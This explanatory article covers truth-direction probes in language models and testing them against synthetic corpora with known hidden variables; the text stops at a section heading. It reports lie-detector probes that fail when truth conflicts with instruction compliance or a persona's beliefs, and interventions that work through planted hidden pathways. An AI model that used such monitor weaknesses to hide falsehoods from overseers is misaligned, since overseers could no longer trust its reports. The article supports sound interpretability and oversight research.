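# Checking truth directions in language models against training data whose hidden variables are known

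## Truth directions and what a known corpus adds

A truth direction is a line through a language model's internal state along which true statements lie towards one end and false statements towards the other. Researchers have reported such lines in many models since 2022. They matter because a model sometimes outputs a falsehood even though its internal state contains the right answer, and a reliable way to read that state would reveal the mismatch. However, ordinary models learn from web text, where true claims also tend to be more frequent and to come from more careful sources, so a line that separates true sentences from false ones could track truth, frequency or the type of source. Some researchers have therefore generated the training text themselves, using an explicit random procedure (a generative process) whose hidden variables they all know.

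### From a sentence to a direction

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Most current models are transformers, which pass the sequence through a stack of layers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream, and each layer reads from it and adds its own result to it. A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a given text. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as its main model, which has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position. These numbers define a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

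Take "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and "The city of Chicago is in Canada", a pair that Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used. One is true, the other false, and they differ in a single word. A researcher runs the model on both and records the residual stream at the full stop, where the model has had access to the whole sentence. After doing the same for several hundred other cities, the researcher fits a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label "true" or "false" from the activations. A linear probe has the form

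p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ))

where h is the vector of activations, μ is its average over the training sentences, w is a list of 4,096 weights and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The vector w is the truth direction. The product w · (h − μ) gives each sentence a score, and if the probe works, Toronto scores high and Chicago low.

The usual measure of success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and perfect reversal, where every false sentence scores higher than every true one, gives 0. Poulis and colleagues found a nearly perfect reversal when they fitted probes to plain city sentences in layers 4 to 10. The probes separated such sentences almost perfectly, but their AUROC fell to about 0 on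 sentences with "not" in them. Marks and Tegmark, who saw a similar reversal, suggest that early layers may record whether a city and a country go together. "Toronto" and "Canada" go together even in the false sentence "The city of Toronto is not in Canada".

Researchers usually find w in one of two ways. Logistic regression searches for the weights that make the correct labels most probable. The other method needs no search and simply subtracts the average activation of the false sentences from that of the true ones. The results can differ even on clean data. Suppose that activations had only two dimensions, that truth moved a point by (1, 0) and falsehood by (−1, 0), and that an unrelated feature, such as city size, moved it by (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The difference between the class means is then (2, 0), which is exactly the direction of truth, because city size averages out. Logistic regression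 finds (1, −1) instead, because city size cancels along that direction, which separates the two classes completely. This direction classifies better than the difference in means, but it is not the direction of truth, since moving an activation along it changes city size as well as truth.

Something similar seems to happen in real models. Marks and Tegmark used the difference between means and logistic regression to fit directions to city sentences in LLaMA-2-13B, then added each direction to the model's activations on false statements about Spanish words. The difference between means moved the model's true-or-false output 77% of the way to its output on true statements. Logistic regression moved it only 13%, although the two methods classified those statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the effects were nearly equal, at 58% and 55%. Logistic regression remains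 a good choice for accuracy, and in *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) it was among the most accurate of four probe types. Neither method helps when the supposedly unrelated feature is correlated with truth. If most of the true sentences were about large cities, the difference between means would tilt towards city size too.

### The first studies and what they left open

Burns, Ye and colleagues developed the idea in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They completed each yes–no question once with "Yes" and once with "No" and searched, without labels, for a direction that gave the two versions confident and opposite scores. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, this method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs after calibration and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. In UnifiedQA, a question-answering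 model, a prefix of wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of the outputs from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not reduce the direction's accuracy. Prefixes with correct answers had a similar effect on the outputs, so the drop may have come from the unfamiliar format rather than from imitating the errors. Burns and colleagues also asked in what sense, if any, they had found "truth". Their answer was preliminary and rested mainly on the fact that the direction carried over from one task to another.

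Marks and Tegmark studied that question with cleaner material, using short, uncontroversial statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. Probes fitted to number comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish statements correctly in the two larger LLaMA-2 models. They also addressed the objection that the direction might mark probable text rather than true text. Truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to a sentence correlated at 0.85 among their plain city sentences. The correlation was −0.89 among negated Spanish statements, because adding "not" to a familiar word pairing makes the statement false. Probes fitted to probable and improbable text did worse than chance on sets where truth and probability were negatively correlated.

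That rules out the possibility that the direction encodes only plausibility. It could still encode whether a statement is commonly believed or verifiable, two properties that Marks and Tegmark say they could not tell apart from truth. A researcher could add popular misconceptions to the test set, but a model trained on web text may have absorbed them. If the probe marks a misconception as true, either the direction encodes common belief or it encodes truth and the model has the fact wrong. To determine which, researchers would need a record of what the training text contained on the subject, who wrote it and how often it appeared. LLaMA-2's training text came with no such record.

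### Rival readings of a successful probe

The literature contains at least six accounts of what a working truth probe reads.

| Reading | What the direction would follow | Where it parts from truth |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Whether this particular statement is correct | Nowhere |
| Frequency | How often the training text makes the claim | A popular misconception |
| Typical author | What the sort of person writing this passage would assert | A flat-earther on the shape of the Earth |
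| Style | Formal or encyclopaedic prose | A hoax in the manner of an encyclopaedia |
| Speaker's reliability | How often this source is right | A good newspaper's occasional error |
| Required answer | The output that the task calls for | A quiz that rewards wrong answers |

A check on the wording of the test sentences should come before any of these. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) trained classifiers only on the letter and word sequences in Marks and Tegmark's statements, without a language model. The classifiers did little better than guessing on most of the datasets but reached accuracies of 0.97 to 0.99 on the two number-comparison datasets, so a high probe score within those two is little evidence of a truth direction. Transfer between datasets is much stronger evidence. When both were trained on number comparisons and tested on the Spanish dataset, the text-only classifier scored 0.49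 and the published probes scored 0.97. The wording of the test sentences cannot explain that result, but a property the model picked up from its training corpus still could.

Frequency is the most natural candidate for such a property. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025), true statements were on average the most familiar to the models, judged by next-token probabilities, followed by false and then fictional ones. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements with typos, inverted word order and translation, and fitted new probes to the altered text. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the AUROC started at 0.96 or above on simple statements and fell as the wording became less probable under the model. The dependence on familiar wording looks solid, but it doesn't show that the direction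 encodes frequency, because the AUROC would also fall if the model failed to recover facts from garbled sentences.

The readings that involve a speaker draw most on *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023). The paper treats web text as the work of many agents, simulated authors who each have their own probability of stating the truth, and calls a group of agents with similar behaviour a persona. If truthful agents also write in a similar style, a model can predict text better by inferring which group is writing. A direction for "truthful group" would then separate true statements from false ones without the model checking the statements themselves. As evidence, Joshi and colleagues fitted probes to the activations of Alpaca, an instruction-following model, while it processed a question and before it had produced an answer. The probes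 predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) of about 65%, which is modest but above chance. Because no answer existed yet, the probes must have used information about the question, perhaps its style or a false assumption in it.

A probe can also learn a character's opinion instead of truth. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) added the invented opinions of a character called Alice to prompts about film reviews, and probes trained without labels learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. There is less evidence that style alone can replace truth in this way. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that changing the register of medical questions left the truth direction largely intact,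 whereas negation and a change of corpus did not.

The most damaging evidence comes from tests in which the true answer violates the prompt's instructions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt a probe of Marks and Tegmark's type for Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on data in which truth conflicts with one other property at a time. The probe scored an AUROC of 0.982 when truth conflicted with likelihood, 0.621 when it conflicted with the belief of a character the model was playing, and 0.070 when it conflicted with compliance with an instruction. For example, a prompt might ask for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The right answer then appeared in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets, and the probe nearly always ranked the wrong one higher. The unfamiliar chat format does not explain this result, because a version of the probe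 adapted to that format did no better than 0.105.

One possible explanation for failures of this type is aliasing, in which two variables agree on every example used to fit a probe. Those examples then can't determine which variable the probe reads. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) sets up a game in which a good player tells an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. In rounds with an ally, the true answer is always the required answer, so a probe fitted only to those rounds could be reading either one.

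### What a generative process supplies

Researchers who write the corpus themselves can turn each reading in the table into a planted variable, a hidden variable that they put into the generative process and record. In the arithmetic corpus of Joshi and colleagues, an agent might assert that "3 op 2 = 5", where the true meaning of "op" is addition and the false meaning is subtraction. The researchers know who wrote each line, how often that agent uses the true meaning, and whether the line uses it. An agent who is right nine times in ten still writes one false line in ten. On those lines reliability and truth value (whether the particular statement is correct) disagree, and the researchers can collect as many of them as they like. They can also use the records to build test sets in which planted variables disagree, and to check by intervention (changing activations during a run) which variable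 the model's predictions depend on.

When the process that generates the training data is known, researchers can also calculate what a perfect predictor would conclude. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) generate examples that state two facts, and one hidden variable decides whether both are correct or both are random picks. Suppose both are correct in 80% of examples and each random pick has 20 options. A predictor that ignores the first fact should give the correct second answer a probability of 0.8 + 0.2/20 = 0.81. A predictor that checks the first fact can do better. If the first fact is right, the probability that the example is truthful is 0.8/0.81, or about 0.988. If it is wrong, that probability is zero, and the correct second answer has only a 1-in-20 chance. The probability that a perfect predictor would give to the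 example being truthful, based on the text so far, is called the optimal belief. Researchers can compare a probe's output with this probability as well as with a yes-or-no label.

Calculating the best possible score exactly can reverse the conclusion drawn from a probe. Garg trained small transformers to pool the results of several simulated studies, where the hidden variable was how far the true effects differed between studies. When the data changed, the share of that variable's variation that a probe could explain fell from 0.64 to 0.34, but the most that could be explained from the same data also fell, from 0.76 to 0.40. The model therefore still captured about 85% of the variation that could be explained, although the probe's scores alone would suggest it captured much less than before. Nobody can calculate this maximum for the published truth probes, so Garg had to assume it was a perfect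 score.

Researchers can also change one variable in the process that generates the corpus, produce a new corpus and retrain the model from scratch. Joshi and colleagues did this with agents who were each truthful about everything or nothing, and again with agents who were each truthful about different operators. If a direction weakens after the change, the feature that was changed helped produce that direction.

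Knowing the variables in a corpus does not guarantee that they vary independently. In the corpus of Ravfogel and colleagues, the correct answer for each subject is by design also the most frequent one, so a direction found there could represent either correctness or frequency.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and prompts

Researchers can start controlling a model's text at three points, and the later they start, the less they know about what the model has processed. They know the most when they generate the whole pretraining corpus, because the model has never processed anything else, but this restricts the work to small models and artificial languages. The arithmetic model of Joshi and colleagues, for example, has four layers and 128 numbers per position.

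Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, so researchers who use it control only that dataset. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. An automatic judge rated 39% of the model's answers to unrelated questions from the same set as truthful before fine-tuning and 74% after; fine-tuning on untruthful answers lowered the figure to 10%. They infer from this, without observing it directly, that the model already had a truthful persona from its pretraining. They also concede that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, a pattern the model could exploit. On a second set of misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the figure only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, although untruthful fine-tuning still cut it to 31%.

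Controlling only the prompts works with any model whose activations researchers can record, including large ones, and Farquhar and colleagues and von Klinski and colleagues both relied on it. They knew what Alice thought and which answer the instructions favoured, but not what the model had already learned about opinionated characters or instructions. They also did not know whether their list of rival variables was complete, and it probably was not. In Gemma 4 31B, von Klinski and colleagues tested a probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" It was nearly perfect against likelihood, persona belief and compliance. But its AUROC was 0.171 when they placed true and false answers under the same prompt, which cast the model as a flat-earther or some other character at odds with the facts.

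## Tests that show which planted variable a direction encodes

Researchers who planted the variables in a corpus can predict how a direction for each variable should behave, and then check which prediction holds. A small invented corpus can illustrate the arithmetic.

### An invented corpus with two agents

Two agents, Nora and Otto, write equally many statements about two topics, rivers and metals. On both topics, Nora states the truth 90% of the time and Otto 10% of the time. Nora might write "The Danube flows into the Black Sea" and Otto "Copper is magnetic". In 1,000 statements, the generative process produces on average:

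| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Nora | 450 | 50 |
| Otto | 50 | 450 |

Suppose a researcher fits a probe to the labels "true" and "false", but the probe reads only which agent is writing. It marks all of Nora's statements as true and all of Otto's as false, and is right on 900 of 1,000 statements. That score alone would make it look like a good truth probe. On a set with 250 statements in each of the four cells, one for each combination of agent and truth value, the same probe scores 50%. On the two small cells, which hold Nora's false statements and Otto's true ones, it scores 0%. A probe that reads the truth value perfectly scores 100% on all three sets. The agent-only probe's AUROC on the three sets is 0.9, 0.5 and 0.

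If Nora were always right and Otto always wrong, the two small cells, Nora's false statements and Otto's true ones, would be empty. The true statements would be exactly Nora's statements, so a probe fitted to truth would be identical to one fitted to speaker. This is complete aliasing. More statements from the same corpus would not show which variable the probe reads, because only statements from the empty cells can separate the two.

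With rates of 90% and 10%, the aliasing is partial, and its effect depends on how the researcher fits the direction. Suppose that truth and agent each shift the activations by a fixed amount. Nora wrote 90% of the true statements and 10% of the false ones, so the difference between the class means contains the whole truth shift plus 80% of the shift from Otto to Nora. The agent's part averages out if every combination of truth value and agent has the same number of statements. Logistic regression has some protection even without this balance, because a probe that relies on the agent is penalized on the 100 exceptions, which are Otto's true statements and Nora's false ones. The probe may still rely on the agent if the name is much easier to read from the activations than the truth value.

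### What switching a variable should do

A probe can show only that a variable is readable. To find out whether the model's predictions depend on it, researchers intervene. A common method takes the score along a direction from one run and puts it into another:

h′ = h + (s′ − s)v

Here h is the original activation, v is the direction scaled to length one, s is the current score v · h, and s′ is the score from the other run. The part of h at right angles to v stays the same.

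The expected result depends on whether the text names the agent who wrote it. Suppose each text begins with an agent's name, followed by several of that agent's statements. The next statement is true with probability 0.9 if the agent is Nora and 0.1 if it is Otto, whatever the earlier statements were. Switching the agent from Nora to Otto should move the model's probability of a true next statement from 0.9 to 0.1. Switching the truth value of the first statement should not change this probability, because the agent's reliability is already known from the name.

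If the text doesn't give the name, the first statement is evidence of who is writing. After one true statement, the odds are nine to one that the writer is Nora, so the chance that the next statement is true is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After one false statement, that chance is 0.18. Switching the first statement between true and false should therefore now have a large effect.

| Statements so far, author hidden | Optimal belief that Nora is writing | Chance that the next statement is true |
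|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| True | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| False | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| True, true | 0.988 | 0.890 |
| True, false | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| True, true, false | 0.9 | 0.82 |

In the second and third rows, truth value and optimal belief about the author are again perfectly correlated, because after a single statement, every true statement goes with a belief of 0.9 and every false one with 0.1. The last row separates them because the latest statement is false but the text as a whole still favours Nora. A direction for the latest truth value should give a low score there, and a direction for the author should give a high one.

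As a further check, switching the topic from rivers to metals should change what the next statement is about but not how likely it is to be true.

### Tests that leave the model unchanged

The easiest test is to score the probe on crossed cells, which contain every combination of the planted variables in equal numbers. Two agents, two truth values and two topics make eight cells. Each cell should be reported separately, because an average of 50% could mean that the probe is guessing in every cell, or that it is always right in half of them and always wrong in the rest. Single statements are also safer to use than long texts. A long text in which Otto is right half the time would be very unusual in this corpus, and if the author were hidden, it would also change the optimal belief about who is writing.

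The next test is whether the probe transfers to agents and topics that the researcher left out when fitting it. This needs more than two agents, say ten like Nora and ten like Otto. A probe that has only learned a list of names will fail on new ones. But a probe that detects the persona "mostly truthful" will still score 90%, so transfer does not replace the crossed cells. The researcher also has to keep the probe fixed, because refitting it to the new agents would let it pick up a different clue, and the result would no longer test the original direction.

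Even if a probe passes both tests, part of its score may come from its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that if activations preserve all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them, even if the model never computed the answer. They measured this with control tasks, which replace the real labels with random ones that a probe can only memorise. In their main example, part-of-speech tagging with the early language model ELMo, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which it kept wherever it appeared. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

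A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes did almost equally well on the real tags, but the network could have reached most of its score by memorizing a tag for each word. When Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its score on the random tags fell to 80.6%, while its score on the real tags hardly changed. They also compared two layers of ELMo. The first gave slightly better tagging than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it had lower selectivity, which is the gap between the real and random scores (26.0 points against 31.4). The first layer may therefore score higher on the real tags because it makes each word's identity easier to access.

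*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a baseline and treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property. Low selectivity is harder to interpret. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works through prompts reached 74.48% on randomly assigned tags, about 20 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations cannot contain the answer to a random task. The objection seems right, because each word's random tag depends only on the word, and activations usually record the word.

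Hewitt and Liang's control needs some adjustment for truth probes. If every test statement concerns a new river, a probe has no memorized words to look up, so its failure on random labels is uninformative. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses controls built around a specific rival variable, position in the chain of thought (a model's written reasoning). Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from the chain will succeed, and states from early in the chain succeed more often. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

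The same method would work for Nora and Otto. The researcher would shuffle the truth labels among Nora's statements and, separately, among Otto's, which would keep the rates of 90% and 10% but break the link between each label and its statement. A probe that detects only which agent made a statement would score 90% on both the real and the shuffled labels, so its selectivity would be zero. A perfect truth probe would score 100% on the real labels, while a probe fitted to the shuffled labels could not reliably exceed 90% on new statements.

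Another baseline is a copy of the model with random weights. The copy has learned nothing, so whatever a probe reads from it must come from the text or the architecture. The name "Nora" would probably still be readable in the copy's activations, and an agent-only probe could again score 90%. The comparison should therefore use the crossed cells, where knowing the name does not help.

### Interventions with a numerical target

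None of these tests shows that the model uses the information the probe detects. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, for example, adding a direction that identified the true answer perfectly made almost none of one model's false answers truthful. But a weak effect does not prove that a direction is irrelevant, because later layers can compensate for the change.

When the process that generates the data is known, researchers can also predict how large an intervention's effect should be. Marks and Tegmark could report how far an intervention moved LLaMA-2's output towards its usual output on true statements, but they could not calculate how far it should have moved. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) could calculate the expected effect in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*. Their process first picks one of two values for a "parent" variable. Two "children" then each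 copy that value with a probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context. The variables appear as symbols in random order. At 0.9, the arithmetic is the same as for Nora and Otto, with the parent as the hidden author and the children as two statements.

They trained 45 transformers of 4,051 parameters each and found a direction that carries the model's belief about the parent. They then moved the activations along it in steps, each corresponding to the evidence from one child. When a child matches its parent with probability 0.9, one step should change the log-odds of the parent's value by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. The prediction for the other child should also change. If the parent is "plus" with probability q, the other child should be "plus" with probability 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q). One step moved the parent's log-odds by slightly less than the target, and the prediction for the other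 child followed this formula closely. The second result is more convincing, because a direction that merely made one parent symbol more likely could have passed the first check but would not be expected to change the prediction for the other child by the right amount.

The experiment also shows how a probe can underestimate a model's confidence. Along this direction, the activations took only three values, for evidence favouring one parent value, evidence favouring the other, and a tie. Two agreeing children produced about the same score as one. The additional confidence appeared later, at the final layer normalisation, which rescales an activation vector to a standard size. The vector was shorter after two children than after one, so rescaling enlarged the belief signal more. In one context per model, Mohammadpour and Franke did not train the model to predict the parent after both children.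 The models still favoured the parent value that the evidence supported, but with less confidence than the evidence justified.

An intervention should also leave the other planted variables unchanged. When a researcher switches a statement from true to false, the topic and any named author should stay the same. A truth direction taken from the class means of the original corpus would fail this check, because it contains 80% of the difference between the agents. In a text that names Nora as its author, switching a statement to false along this direction would also shift the author towards Otto and lower the chance of a true next statement, which should stay at 0.9.

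The check needs to cover several contexts. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) built a small network in which the same intervention gives the intended answer in one context and an unrelated third answer in another. Testing only the first context would have missed the problem.

### Right answers by the wrong route

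An intervention can have its intended effect and still be misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network of three hidden units that copies its input. For an input x, the hidden units are (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. Only the third unit carries the input to the output, because the first is not connected to the output and the second is always zero.

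We can patch the score from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units. The scores differ because the first unit differs between the runs. The patch spreads that difference over both units, changing the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had replaced the input. Judged by its effect, this direction carries the input as well as the third unit does, although the network never uses the direction to carry the input.

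Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. The model has to complete sentences that introduce two people and then repeat one of the names. If Mary and John go to a store and John hands some milk to someone, for example, the correct next word is "Mary". They searched for a direction that records which name came first, and looked inside a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately. It has 3,072 hidden numbers but passes on only 768, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on anything later. Patching along the best direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average. After they removed the part of the direction that has no connection to the output, the reduction was 13.5%. Replacing the MLP's entire hidden state slightly increased the preference. A direction in the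 residual stream behaved much better, with reductions of 140.7% before a similar removal and 127.5% after it. (A reduction above 100% means that the preference reversed.)

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They applied the removal test to the third unit in the toy network, which actually carries the signal. With the disconnected part removed, the patch from 1 to 5 gave 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction also fails the test. They consider such results ordinary facts about the geometry of activations.

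The objection to the test is sound, but the output is 1.8 only if the remaining part of the direction is left at its reduced length. When it is rescaled to length one, as patching along a line requires, the output is 5 again. The misleading direction likewise gives 2.6 at the reduced length and 5 at length one. So in this network, neither version of the removal test distinguishes the two directions.

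Wu and colleagues also considered the evidence from real models weak. The MLP patch had changed only 4.2% of GPT-2's answers, which they read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so one can matter without changing the final answer. In a second experiment, on factual recall, they had fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. It remains unclear how common the problem is in practice, but the two groups' results agree on where to look. Wu and colleagues also had little success in the MLP (about 4%) and much more in the residual stream (about 70%). Most truth directions come from the residual stream, so they are less vulnerable to this problem.

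The difference between class means is a standard truth direction, but adding it can produce activations that never occur naturally. Grant and colleagues give an example with two inputs in each of two classes. Adding the difference between the means moves both inputs of one class into the other, as intended, but for one of the two, the change works entirely through a hidden unit that is inactive on all four natural inputs. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention departs from natural activations.

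That distance is a poor guide. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four pretrained models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but an intervention could activate them. Switching the pathways off showed which successful interventions had depended on them. On a task about gendered pronouns, the interventions that depended on the planted pathways tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. The method used to find the direction mattered more. When an optimiser searched for any direction that produced the right answer, 81–100% of its successes on that task went through the planted pathways, provided the pathways pushed individual units outside their usual range.

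In unmodified models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions, including those based on class means, depended on units outside their usual range. However, their detector caught at most 2.6% of cases in which a planted pathway kept every unit within its usual range, so the 0.8% figure does not rule out wrong routes of this kind.

A known corpus gives some protection against a wrong route, which would have to reproduce many predictions at once. It would have to give 0.1 after a change of named author, 0.18 after a false statement by a hidden author, and 0.82 after two true statements and a false one. Researchers lose this protection if they use the same predictions to search for the direction, so they should set some aside for the final test.

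### Retraining on an altered corpus

The test that takes the most compute changes the generative process and trains a new model. Suppose that Nora and Otto are now both right half the time. Learning the facts still helps the model predict how a statement ends, because the true answer remains the most likely single ending as long as there are several wrong ones. But a completed statement's truth value no longer helps predict the next statement. If the new model has no truth direction at the end of a statement, the original model probably formed one because truth helped identify the author. That would explain why the direction arose, but not whether it encoded truth value or the author's reliability, because the change could make both kinds of direction useless.

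A different alteration separates these two possibilities better. It makes Nora right 90% of the time about rivers and 10% of the time about metals, and Otto the reverse. Each agent is then right half the time overall, and half the statements on each topic are true. A probe that reads only the agent or only the topic scores 50%. A linear probe that reads both, but not their combination, can reach 90% accuracy on at most three of the four agent–topic pairs, so it scores at most 70% overall. A model could still represent "an expert on this topic is writing" as a separate feature, and a probe that reads that feature would score 90%. However, it would label all of Nora's false statements about rivers as true.

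Each version of the corpus needs several training runs, since two models can differ by chance even when their data come from the same process. Mohammadpour and Franke trained 15 models, each with 4,051 parameters, for each choice of held-out context. Training that many models the size of LLaMA-2 would be infeasible.

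## Arithmetic written by truthful and untruthful agents

Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers on two versions of their arithmetic corpus, one with a group of agents who are truthful about everything and one without. They wanted to learn whether a model needs such a group to tell true answers from false ones.

### The persona hypothesis

The experiment builds on Jacob Andreas's 2022 proposal that a language model infers what sort of agent wrote a text and continues it according to that agent's goals and beliefs. Joshi and colleagues add the persona hypothesis, which holds that models group similar agents into personas and use these to separate true statements from false ones. In their example, Wikipedia and scientific publications both have a formal tone and cite heavily, so a model can assign them to the same persona. If the training text covers a topic only in scientific publications,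 the model can still predict that Wikipedia will be truthful about it.

The hypothesis also implies that a model should not be able to extend truthfulness to a context in which it has never seen a truthful statement. The general idea is still current. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives its own account of predictive models and personas on its Alignment Science Blog and credits Andreas, among others.

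The arithmetic corpus, unlike web text, has no tone and no citations, so its agents can resemble each other only in what they assert.

### How the corpus is written

Each line of the corpus names an agent and then gives one equation. The generative process picks the agent a, the operator and two whole numbers x and y at random. Every operator has one true meaning and one false meaning, and the process fills in the answer z as follows:

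z = op_T(x, y) with probability p(a, op), and op_F(x, y) otherwise

The value of p is random, above 0.8 if the agent is truthful about the operator and below 0.2 if it is not. Joshi and colleagues never set p to exactly 0 or 1, to stay closer to real text.

In the probing experiment, an operator's true meaning is x + y + r₁ and its false meaning is x + y + r₂. The process draws both constants from the range 0 to 70, separately for each operator. If r₁ is 12 and r₂ is 45, the truthful agent A would usually write "20 op 31 = 63", and the untruthful agent C would usually write "20 op 31 = 96".

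Nothing in the arithmetic makes 63 more correct than 96. Two agents use one set of meanings and two use the other, so the corpus would have the same statistics if the researchers swapped the labels "true" and "false" throughout. A model can learn from it that A and B agree with each other and that C and D do, but not which pair is right. The "truthful persona" in this corpus is a group of agents who share meanings and are truthful only according to the researchers' labels.

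### Probes fitted on half the operators

The two versions of the corpus differ in who is truthful about what. With eight operators, they look like this:

| Agent | Corpus with a truthful persona | Corpus without one |
|---|---|---|
| A | Truthful on all eight operators | Truthful on operators 1 and 2 |
| B | Truthful on all eight | Truthful on operators 3 and 4 |
| C | Truthful on none | Truthful on operators 5 and 6 |
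| D | Truthful on none | Truthful on operators 7 and 8 |

Joshi and colleagues also used 12, 16 and 20 operators. Both operands run from 1 to 100, which gives 10,000 equations per agent and operator, or 320,000 for the smallest corpus. They trained a four-layer transformer with a width of 128 from scratch on 70% of the equations.

They then fitted linear probes to the activations at the equals sign, before the model had produced an answer, to predict whether that answer would be true. They fitted the probes on half the operators and tested them on the other half, so that the probes could not succeed by memorising which agent is truthful about which operator. They repeated this with three random splits and reported the best layer's F1 score on the test operators.

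The probes scored higher in the corpus with a truthful persona, regardless of the number of operators. In the other corpus, the scores varied widely between splits. Joshi and colleagues conclude that a model can distinguish true from false only if truthful agents form a group.

The wide variation comes from how the operators are split between fitting and testing. In the corpus without a persona, A is truthful on two of eight operators. If both are in the half used for fitting, A is truthful on half of those operators and on none of the test operators, so whatever the probe learns about A will cause errors on the test operators. Choosing the best layer is unlikely to have created the gap, since picking the highest of several noisy scores helps the noisier corpus more.

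A more serious problem is that the corpora also differ in how often agents are truthful, which is in half of the agent–operator pairs in the first and a quarter in the second. This changes the score of a probe that has learned nothing. If truthful answers are the positive class, a probe that always predicts "truthful" has an F1 of 0.67 in the first corpus and 0.40 in the second. If F1 is instead averaged over both classes, weighted by their size, a probe that always predicts "untruthful" scores 0.33 in the first and 0.64 in the second. The difference in probe scores between the corpora could therefore look too large or too small, depending on which version of F1 is used.

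A fairer comparison would keep two truthful agents on every operator but vary which two. Four agents make six pairs, so with 12 operators, each pair could be the truthful one on two of them. Every agent would then be truthful on half the operators, and each operator would have as many true answers as false ones, but there would be no stable group of truthful agents.

### Agents who meet an operator for the first time

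The second experiment tests the model's own answers instead of a probe, and it gives stronger evidence for the persona hypothesis. It has seven agents and four operators. A and B are truthful on all four operators, and C is truthful on none. The other agents, D to G, appear in training with only three of the operators. D is untruthful on all three, G is truthful on all three, and E and F are in between. The experiment tests what the model predicts each of these four agents will write with the fourth operator.

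The meanings differ more here than in the probing experiment. One true meaning gives the first two digits of x + x, while its false counterpart adds the last digit of x + y to the first two digits of y. For x = 57 and y = 38, the answers are 11 and 43. Joshi and colleagues chose meanings of similar complexity so that the model would learn them at similar times. They ran the experiment four times, assigning the meanings at random.

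The model extended G's truthfulness and D's untruthfulness to the new operator, and its results varied much less between runs than they did for E and F. With a comparison corpus in which A, B and C were each truthful on two of the four operators, the model gave the true answer a probability close to 0 in some runs and close to 1 in others.

The model could not have memorised G's answers, because G never appeared with the fourth operator in training. Frequency doesn't explain the result either. A, B and C wrote all of the training equations for that operator, and if the probabilities average 0.9 for truthful agents and 0.1 for untruthful ones, 63% of those equations are true. A model that followed frequency would therefore expect the true answer from D as well. The remaining explanation is that the model predicts an agent's answers from those of similar agents. This is good evidence that the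 model groups agents, but it doesn't establish that the model represents truth, since grouping consistent liars would improve its predictions in the same way.

### Both answers are readable, whoever writes

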